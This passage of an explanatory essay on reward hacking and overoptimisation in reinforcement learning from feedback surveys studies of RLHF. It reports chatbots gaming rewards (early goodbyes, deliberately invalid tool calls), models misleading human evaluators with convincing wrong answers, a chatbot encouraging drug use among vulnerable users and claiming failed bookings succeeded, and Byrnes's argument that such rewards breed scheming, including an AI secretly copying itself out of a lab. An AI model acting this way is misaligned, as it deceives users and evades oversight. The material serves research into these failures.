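| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28 per cent gain is statistically solid but small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

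The unwanted habit was saying goodbye. People often leave a heart as a conversation ends, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The approval model learned this association, and the chatbots trained on it began to close conversations early. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition in the moderate version, but its use of "bye" had still nearly tripled.

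Helpfulness also fell. Han and colleagues put the largest drop at 16 per cent, but that percentage means little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. If the scores use the usual Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56 per cent of the time.

The way the researchers combined the rewards may have made the habit harder to prevent. Each reward model scored answers only to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model did not score answers to the Love prompts, and only the KL penalty could discourage a needless goodbye there. The researchers suggest rewarding Love only when helpfulness is high. A later section discusses such ways of combining rewards.

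### Goblins and broken tool calls

A reward can also affect behaviour in situations where the developer never applied it. OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often after the launch of GPT-5.1 in 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, a playful style that users could select. This style accounted for 2.5 per cent of answers but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other answers.

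OpenAI compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same problems that contained neither word. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creatures higher. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training creature words increased by almost the same proportion with and without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to answers given without the instructions. It also found creature words in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and fine-tuning on a model's own output can reinforce such a habit. The parallel rise is good evidence of transfer, though training a model without the Nerdy reward would have tested this more directly.

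OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. When employees tried the new model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they immediately noticed that it often mentioned goblins, and the company had to add an instruction to suppress these mentions.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, found two unintended behaviours in its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a system that turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. In A/B tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

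Composer has to call tools, for example to read a file. At first, the developers discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the chance of failure is 80 per cent. Trying is then worth −0.6 on average, and an invalid call is worth 0. As with a trainer's silence, leaving an outcome unscored gave it a value the developers had not chosen. They fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

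The other habit was asking too many questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so the model could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user to clarify the request. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave the model a reason to stop asking. The developers noticed the change in its editing rate and adjusted the reward.

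Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from live users, but also harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done will object. But live users are a good check only on faults they notice and dislike, such as a broken tool call. The argument is less convincing for flattery, which the users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like.

### What testing one term at a time can catch

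The cases differ in where the weakness was and in how a developer could have found it.

| Case | Where the weakness was | Could a test of that part alone have revealed it? | What the added signal did well |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack | The task reward accepted a hallucinated oracle | Not by training on it, but possibly by checking the rule for success | Taught skills that also helped the agent find the real oracle |
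| GPT-4o | Probably in user feedback, together with other changes | Perhaps, with a measure of sycophancy | A thumbs-down usually marks a real fault |
| Love reactions | The approval model favoured farewells | Yes, by reading its highest-scoring replies | More hearts and a warmer tone |
| Nerdy personality | The style reward favoured creature words | Yes, for someone who knew to look for them | OpenAI reported no measured benefit |
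| Composer | The rules left some outcomes unpenalised | Yes, by checking what unscored replies earned | More lasting edits and fewer complaints |

Only NetHack clearly fits the definition of misalignment by composition, though GPT-4o may too. The farewells, goblins and broken tool calls came from flaws in a single reward or in the rules for applying it. In Meta's case, the other rewards probably helped limit the damage.

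A developer can test a reward term alone in two ways. One is to train an agent on it and watch what happens, which in NetHack would have shown only an agent that never found the oracle. The other is to look directly at what the term rewards. Han and colleagues found that the replies with the highest predicted Love were often farewells, and that the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. They had also checked beforehand that the model did not strongly favour long replies, and reply length barely changed in training.

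Developers cannot tell from inspection alone how several acceptable reward terms will combine, so they also have to test the sum. Guo, Yang and colleagues did this for one term in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a language model trained on a sum of rewards. Rules scored its answers in mathematics and coding, learned models scored helpfulness and safety, and another term rewarded reasoning in a single language. The researchers trained with and without the language term and found that it slightly reduced performance, but they kept it because it made the text easier to read.

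The researchers were more cautious with the learned preference rewards and used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use might lead to reward hacking. Over the whole stage, scores on two tests of how well people like a model's answers rose by about 25 and 17 points, while scores on three mathematics tests rose by less than two. The preference gains may overstate the method's benefit, since the researchers built the helpfulness data with a prompt format from one of the two preference tests.

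Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computing. Five changes can be combined in 31 ways, and each of Meta's training runs took 256 processors for one to two days. A developer could use less computing by training only six models, one with all five changes and five that each leave out a different one. In the invented example above, removing either new signal would bring back the candid answer. The developer would then learn that the two signals were causing the flattery together, but only if one of the tests measured flattery.

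## What happens when an agent optimises a learned model of approval?

An approval model learns from behaviour that people have already judged. The agent then searches for whatever the model scores highest, which may be behaviour that nobody has judged. Some of what it finds is overrated rather than better. As the search continues, the overrated share tends to grow, so predicted approval keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. Researchers call it overoptimisation when quality falls.

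### How a search selects for errors

The learned model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error. These errors may average zero across ordinary answers, but they average above zero among the top-scoring ones, because an answer can score highly by being good or by being overrated.

Suppose quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a chatbot writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, that answer scores about 3.5 points above average but is only about 1.8 points better. With 1,000 answers, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Random noise, which comes from inconsistent judges or too few labels, inflates the chosen answer's score, but half of each gain in score is still a real gain in quality. More labels of the same kind reduce the noise.

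Behaviour unlike anything people have compared is more dangerous. Suppose people compared only answers of 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones were usually better. A model that learns "longer is better" may judge all of those answers correctly. The agent can then write a 3,000-word answer, and the model will extrapolate and score it very highly. A few comparisons that include very long answers would correct this, but more comparisons between short ones would not.

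A false cue is a feature that accompanies approval in the training data without making the behaviour better. Farewells were such a cue in Meta's chatbot experiment. More of the same data only strengthens the association. The developer needs examples that separate the cue from quality, such as a goodbye to someone who still wants help. (If people really do approve of something bad, the model predicts them correctly and the fault lies in the approval itself.)

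Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace all such failures to compression. A single score has to stand for truthfulness, tone, safety and much else, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. Training then pushes the agent towards answers that the evaluator's data barely covered, where easily produced features such as length or deference dominate the score. This explains why the problem is so widespread, but compression alone does not make an agent worse. The agent learns to prefer the fabricated proof only if it is easier to produce or scores slightly higher than the valid one.

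### An example with three answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of a false cue. A chatbot can give three answers to a prompt, and the approval model's score for each is 0.6 times its true quality plus 0.4 times the strength of the cue.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Cue | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
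| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

A developer who tested this model on the chatbot's ordinary output would probably be satisfied. The correlation between score and quality is 0.88, and if the developer draws two different answers at random, the model ranks them correctly 92 per cent of the time. All its mistakes involve answer 3, which the chatbot rarely gives.

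Training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Gans gives the average quality at the start and in the limit, and the other values follow from this formula.

| β | Probabilities of answers 1, 2, 3 | Average score | Average quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
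| 0.05 | 0.89, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.47 |
| 0.035 | 0.92, 0.02, 0.07 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.77, 0.00, 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 0.31, 0.00, 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| Towards 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

Light training helps because it mostly moves probability from answer 2 to answer 1, and the approval model ranks those two correctly. Quality peaks at about 0.862, when answer 2 has nearly disappeared. Further training moves probability from answer 1, the best, to answer 3, the worst. Their scores differ by only 0.02, but at β = 0.005 this difference multiplies the odds of answer 3 against answer 1 by about 55. Once β is below about 0.008, the chatbot is worse than it was before training. The average score rises throughout, so the developer can't use it to detect the drop in quality.

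### Learned rewards in robots and Atari games

Early experiments showed both the promise of approval models and this failure. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents with feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agents' experience. In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched those trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, for which they had no obvious reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

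To test whether ongoing feedback on the agent's latest behaviour mattered, the researchers also trained models only on comparisons from the beginning of training. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. A program that always preferred the clip with the higher game reward supplied the labels, so human error did not cause the failure. Early play probably contains many lost points and few well-earned ones, so the model would have learned only part of the game's reward.

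In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using recordings of expert play and up to 6,800 comparisons. They then froze the finished approval model from a successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Because this model had learned from comparisons made throughout the first agent's training, one might expect the second agent to learn more easily.

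The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained with live labels in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model. A model that is accurate enough to train one agent may therefore be unsafe for the next, which can explore different parts of the game. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the labels were frozen. With live labels, the score sometimes fell temporarily as predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

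### Two curves

A game score lets researchers see when predicted and true reward diverge. Chatbot answers have no such score, and asking people to grade every stage of many training runs would be expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large model in place of people. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), judged pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its judgements. The researchers then optimised a chatbot against one of the smaller models and graded its answers with the gold one.

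They optimised in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N answers and the developer keeps the one that the small model scores highest, without any further training. The other method was reinforcement learning. If K is the KL divergence from the starting chatbot and d is its square root, the gains in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

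The coefficients a and b have different values for each method and reward model. Roughly, a describes how fast quality rises at first, and b how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

| Method | d at the peak | Gain at the peak | KL at which the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | a/(2b) | a²/(4b) | 4 times the KL at the peak |
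| Reinforcement learning | e^(a/b − 1) | b·e^(a/b − 1) | About 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The last column assumes the formulas still hold that far out. For best-of-N with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or a KL of 6.25, reached by keeping the best of about 1,400 answers. Halving b would double the peak gain and quadruple the KL at which it occurs.

Larger reward models allowed a higher peak, and the coefficients changed smoothly with model size. Reinforcement learning also needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

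### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao and his co-authors varied the number of comparisons too, but found no equally clean rule for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest achievable gain in true quality grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

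The reasoning treats the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a bell curve. The best of n such draws is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average. Since M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, even someone who used the data perfectly could not expect to find an answer much more than √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. K sets a separate limit, because a chatbot that stays close to its starting point cannot make its best answers much more likely.

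A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the judgements, and models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 of them. The researchers sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N could reach. When the labels always followed the gold score, the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in these peaks. When noise changed about a third of the labels, it explained about 95 to 96 per cent. A formula based on log M without the square root fitted the smallest model's results about equally well, so the experiment is stronger evidence against much faster growth than for the square root.

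Adding labels brings sharply diminishing returns under this rule. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40 per cent. The experiment may also overstate what labels alone contribute, because Aouad and colleagues enlarged the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, and this variety may matter as much as the number of comparisons.

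The theory suggests a stopping rule in which K grows no faster than log(pM). Here p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and M is the number of comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 12.6 if p is 1, but 5.7 if p is one in a thousand. Developers have no obvious way to measure p, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a known limit than for finding one. For example, ten times as many comparisons would justify raising the limit on K by about 2.3.

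The proof also helps explain why quality falls at all. It uses an ideal approval model that scores every answer at its expected quality given the comparisons. An answer that nobody has compared gets an average score, so the agent has no reason to seek it out. The average score of whatever the agent chooses then equals its expected quality, so further optimisation can stop improving quality but cannot reduce it. Real approval models extrapolate and give some unfamiliar answers scores that the data do not justify.

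### A reward for looking like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, show how quickly training can exploit a known flaw in a reward. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was a hand-written formula that gave credit for citations, legal jargon and length, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and ignored whether the answer was right. Because the formula wasn't learned, the experiment doesn't show how approval models acquire errors.

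| Result on 320 test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Properly formatted answers | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct among those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model mostly stopped answering. The last accuracy comparison uses only about 35 answers from after training, so it is weak evidence that the model could still reason about the law. In a smaller test of 84 questions, the model answered five and got one right.

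Sahoo and Shenk offer two explanations for the missing answers. The model may have learned not to commit itself, since the formula did not penalise a missing answer, or its responses may have been cut off before they reached one. The prompt asked for "yes" or "no" at the end, the limit was 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and by the second half of training the average response was 250 tokens long. The formula rewarded length up to about 308 words, which would not fit within the limit. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers have not done so. They also trained only one model with one random seed.

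### When a KL penalty does not help

A KL penalty limits how far the agent's overall behaviour moves from its starting point, but not how much the reward model can overrate a single answer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger.

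Suppose that one answer in t² is overrated by at least t points. One in a million is then overrated by 1,000 points or more. A chatbot could behave normally 99.9 per cent of the time and give one of these answers otherwise. Its average score would rise by about 1 point, and its KL divergence from the starting model would be at most 0.001 × log(1,000,000), or 0.014. If it chose answers overrated by a million points instead, the score would rise by about 1,000 and the KL would still be at most 0.028. In general, giving such answers with probability δ brings

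$$\text{extra score} \approx \delta t \qquad\text{at a KL of at most}\qquad 2\,\delta \log t.$$

Because t grows much faster than log t, the chatbot can raise its score without limit while adding almost no KL divergence, however strong the penalty is. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the overrated answers are of ordinary quality, and the optimisation leaves the chatbot no better than before.

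Light-tailed errors prevent this. If the errors follow a bell curve, moving a small probability δ onto outputs with error t adds about δt²/2 to the KL divergence, and as t grows the penalty soon outweighs the extra score. Kwa and his co-authors proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty leads to better behaviour. They also tested existing reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails, so heavy-tailed errors are more a concern for future rewards than for those in use.

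A reward can have light tails and still be unsafe. No score in the three-answer example is above 0.64, and Sahoo and Shenk capped each feature in their formula at three standard deviations from its usual value. Training still exploited both rewards because their errors were not independent of quality, and capping a score removes the heavy tail without removing false cues.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of approval models that a developer fits separately, for example on different samples of the data. If three models have independent errors with equal variance, their average has a third of the error variance of a single model. Christiano and colleagues averaged three such models.

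Disagreement between the models in an ensemble can also indicate unfamiliar behaviour. Suppose that three models score Gans's rare third answer at 0.84, 0.64 and 0.44, but the common first answer at 0.64, 0.62 and 0.60. Answer 3 still has the higher average. If the developer subtracts one standard deviation from each average, answer 3 drops to 0.44 and answer 1 to 0.60, so answer 1, the better answer, now scores higher. If all three models have learned the same cue, though, each gives answer 3 about 0.64, so the subtraction barely lowers its score and it still beats answer 1.

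Studies of chatbots fit this distinction. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) used a gold model as judge and found that cautious scores of this kind nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-N sampling. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because all the models in an ensemble could make the same errors.

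Developers can also use disagreement to choose which behaviour people should judge next, but this seems less reliable. Christiano and colleagues found that it made results worse on some tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over choosing clips at random.

### Fresh labels

New labels work because an overoptimised agent more often gives the answers that the learned model overrates, which exposes errors that were hidden. At the start of the three-answer example, only about 4 per cent of randomly drawn pairs compare answer 3 with another answer. After training at β = 0.005, 43 per cent do, so people who compare a few dozen pairs would soon reveal that the model overrates answer 3.

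People can correct the agent only after it has behaved badly. That is acceptable in a video game, but not where a single action can do lasting damage. An exploit also has to be common enough to appear in the sample that people judge. Christiano and colleagues asked for labels less often as training went on, in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so an exploit that appeared late would take longer to correct.

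Ibarz and colleagues considered labelling new clips during training an effective defence in Atari, but most of their labels came from a program that knew the game's reward and so could not mistake an exploit for good play. When people labelled clips during training, the agent still sometimes got stuck. They tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and this created what the researchers called "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour.

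Wang and colleagues object more broadly that when an agent and its evaluator keep adapting to each other, they often settle into shared blind spots instead of removing them. The reward pits are a small example of how this could happen, since new labels from the same people can repeat the same misjudgement. New labels therefore work well for correcting the model's wrong predictions about people, provided those people notice the fault.

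### Stopping early

If training stopped at the best point, Gans's chatbot would have a quality of 0.862 instead of 0.4. To find that point, the developer needs a measure of quality other than the reward. In the legal experiment, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 per cent at step 15 to 33 per cent at step 45 of 476. The reward rose steadily, so a developer would have had to check the answers to know to stop in the first tenth of training.

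The second measure must also be independent of the reward. Sahoo and Shenk designed a warning score to detect empty legal style, but in practice it depended mostly on length, which also raised the reward. After training, nearly every answer had a warning score close to the maximum, so the score could no longer separate better answers from worse ones.

A KL penalty can limit optimisation in much the same way as early stopping. Gao et al. found that adding one did not improve the gold score at a given KL, although they cautioned that this might depend on their training settings. DeepSeek also limited optimisation by using learned preference rewards only briefly, late in training. These limits reduce the damage but don't correct the approval model, and they also prevent improvements that a better model would have allowed.

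### From stand-in judges to people

Experiments that use a program or a large model as the judge can collect hundreds of thousands of labels and measure the "true" score exactly. How well such a judge represents people varies by task. In the robotics experiments, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on one task, where they were more useful. In that task, people were asked to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, which helped it learn. In Atari games, human labels often did about as well as a set of the program's labels that was 40 per cent smaller.

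Ibarz and colleagues found larger differences. Human labels were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in Beamrider. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked clips down when the character died, although the game score has no penalty for dying. This is a consistent difference in what the judge wants. Aouad and colleagues simulated noisy judges by changing labels at random, more often when two answers were close in quality. Enough labels average out that random noise, but not a habit that most judges share.

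The general pattern of a rise followed by a plateau or a fall would probably also appear with human labels, because it depends on an imperfect model and a strong search, not on who supplied the labels. The peak is much less likely to be in the same place. Imitating a larger model may be easier for a small language model than predicting human judgements, so these experiments may understate overoptimisation. The gold model can also be wrong about what people want, so its score could keep rising after people had begun to like the answers less.

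Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Meta's experiment with predicted hearts provides some evidence from real users. Optimising the model was still increasing actual hearts at the highest weight tested, so they had not yet peaked, even though helpfulness had already fallen.

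## Would a perfect model of approval be enough?

A perfect approval model would score every behaviour exactly as the person would. The agent could no longer exploit the model's errors, which caused most of the problems in the previous section. But it would still be maximising approval, which is one person's judgement at one moment, based on what that person can see. People sometimes approve of things that are bad for them, and a capable agent may find ways to change the person or interfere with the model.

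### Wrong answers that people accept

Suppose the plate robot's owner checks that the sink is empty but never opens the dishwasher. A robot that hides the dirty plate in a drawer gets the same approval as one that puts it in the dishwasher. If hiding takes two actions and loading takes three, then with γ = 0.9 one unit of approval at the end has a discounted value of 0.9 for hiding and 0.81 for loading. A robot trained on a perfect model of this owner's approval would therefore learn to hide plates.

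In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training has a similar effect on real people, using two tasks with checkable answers. In one, a language model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of a benchmark's tests, 34 on average.

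The researchers used three training rewards that imitated human judgement. For the passages, one reward model was trained on judgements of such arguments by people with no time limit, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For the programs, the reward was 1 for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged output from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per passage question and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

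| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, model of untimed judges | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, model of Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. A coin toss between the two answers would be wrong half the time, so the evaluators in the first row ended up doing worse than chance.

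The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs became harder to read but often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. One of them passed only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The original model's attempt passed 58.3 per cent, and its mistake was easy to find.

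When Wen and colleagues trained the model on correctness itself, it got better at the task and misled people far less often when it was wrong. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

The three training rewards were imperfect models of the evaluators. But the final judgements came from the evaluators themselves, and their approval rose, so a perfect model of them would also have scored the trained model above the original. Better evaluators would probably help more than a better model of the same evaluators, though the researchers did not vary how much time or skill the evaluators had.

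The effect can also reinforce itself. If the agent is right with probability p, and people accept right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, its approval rate is

$$A = p\,t + (1-p)\,f.$$

Suppose t, the approval rate for right answers, is 80 per cent. If f, the approval rate for wrong answers, is 41 per cent, being right 10 percentage points more often raises approval by 3.9 points. If f is 65 per cent, the same improvement raises approval by only 1.5 points. The agent therefore gains less approval from improving its accuracy as it gets better at defending wrong answers.

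People can read a flattering answer without overlooking anything and still prefer it to one that would serve them better, as many users seem to have done with OpenAI's GPT-4o update in 2025. A perfect model of approval would reproduce that preference. A developer could instead ask people to rate advice a month later, when they know how it turned out, but the model would then have a different target, and the labels would be fewer and arrive later.

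### Lies that nobody detects

A person who wants honesty will disapprove of the lies they notice. Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that this disapproval cannot teach an agent to be honest. He calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on what the agent visibly does and on the state of the world. Nearly every reward in use fits this definition, including reward models that score a chatbot's text. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught.

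A little arithmetic shows the incentive. Let honesty earn 0, an undetected lie earn g and a detected lie cost p. If the person detects the lie with probability q, lying pays when

$$(1-q)\,g - q\,p > 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q < \frac{g}{g+p}.$$

With g = 1 and p = 10, the agent gains on average by lying whenever the chance of detection is below about 9 per cent. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers this threshold to about 1 per cent, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. An agent that can tell safe lies from risky ones therefore earns more than one that is always honest.

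Byrnes goes much further and expects agents trained on these rewards to end up scheming, by which he means acting cooperative while looking for chances to do something extremely harmful. His main example is an AI that secretly copies itself out of the laboratory to gather money and computing power. He accepts that the argument isn't airtight, because training doesn't always find the strategy with the highest reward. He is mainly concerned with future systems that learn and plan somewhat like human brains, and would extend the argument to language models only if they came to get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning.

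One reply is that developers can set traps, giving the agent what looks like a safe opportunity to misbehave and punishing it if it does. Byrnes thinks this teaches the agent to recognise traps. He compares the agent to a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished several times for trying to escape, but who will still leave if a riot leaves the gates open and the guards gone. The analogy assumes part of the conclusion, though, because the prisoner wanted his freedom before anyone punished him, whereas an agent's goals come at least partly from training.

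Another reply is that training may favour "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes answers that agents already learn rules with exceptions when the exceptions predict reward. For example, an agent can learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

A more promising idea is to improve the evaluator as the agent improves, for instance by giving people AI assistants that help them detect lies. Byrnes concedes that this could stop small deceptions from growing into large ones, but says that the assistants will still miss something and may be scheming themselves. In the comments on his post, Byrnes discusses a way to avoid scheming assistants, in which a trustworthy human oversees the first assistant and each trustworthy assistant helps oversee the next. He accepted this counterargument to his original wording and rewrote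 the passage, but he doubts the approach for other reasons.

People have also pointed out that developers routinely train chatbots on human feedback without producing anything that wants to seize power. Byrnes says this is because the training is weak, mostly adjusting abilities the model already has, and because it focuses on short tasks. He adds that newer models, which developers train more heavily on tasks with checkable answers, have often lied and cheated. Developers could train those lies away because they were obvious, but he worries about lies that are harder to notice.

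The arithmetic supports his narrower claim that a behaviourist reward favours undetected lies over honesty. But neither the arithmetic nor the prison analogy shows that an agent which learns to tell such lies would also want to escape, because that depends on how training generalises.

Byrnes's alternative is a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking, but he doesn't explain in detail how to build one. Wen and colleagues tried a simpler version using a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The method had detected bad programs almost perfectly when researchers deliberately trained a model to write them, but it did little better than guessing on models that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training. An evaluator of the agent's thoughts can also be wrong, and an agent trained against it may learn to think in ways the evaluator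 misjudges.

### A chatbot that singles out some users

A chatbot that earns its reward from users often knows something about who is rating it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users, and after each round of conversations the researchers updated the chatbot on the ratings and repeated the process. They had chosen four situations in which they expected trouble:

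- **Therapy.** Users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as taking drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** A booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to claim success or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, since users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated later messages more highly.
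- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.

The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all these conversations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

Most people who talk to a chatbot about addiction probably don't want it to encourage their addiction. The researchers therefore ran the therapy test again with only 2 per cent of users rewarding encouragement. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested independence. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2 per cent and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this without an explicit statement that a user was gullible,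 by using other differences between users.

A made-up example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose typical users score sensible advice 0.8 and encouragement 0.1, while vulnerable users score sensible advice 0.2 and encouragement 0.9.

| Policy | Average score with 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 0.788 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.116 |
| Encouragement for vulnerable users only | 0.802 |

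The targeted policy is best however small the vulnerable group is, as long as the chatbot can recognise its members, though the advantage shrinks as the group does. A developer who tracked the average would see a gain of 0.014 and might welcome it.

Greater accuracy makes this problem worse. A crude approval model that predicted only the average user's rating would score sensible advice at 0.788 and encouragement at 0.116, so the chatbot would give everyone sensible advice. A perfect model would predict each user's own rating and reward the chatbot for telling users apart. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are safer in this respect, because the chatbot usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge its answer.

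The researchers then tried to prevent the harm. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, this removed the lies but left the subtler behaviour of talking users out of their trips, which the filter detected less reliably.

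Public tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training, and when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the scores matched those of the original model. To find the harmful behaviour, a developer would have had to look at conversations with the affected users. Safety examples improved some test scores but did not remove the harmful behaviour from the therapy conversations.

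When the researchers let a trained chatbot write private notes before it replied, the notes almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The notes may not show how the model arrived at its answer, but a developer who reads them may find a caring explanation for a harmful reply.

Because all the users were simulated, the experiment shows what training can do if a few real users would reward harmful replies, but not how many would. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice task in particular was unrealistic.

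### When it pays to change the person

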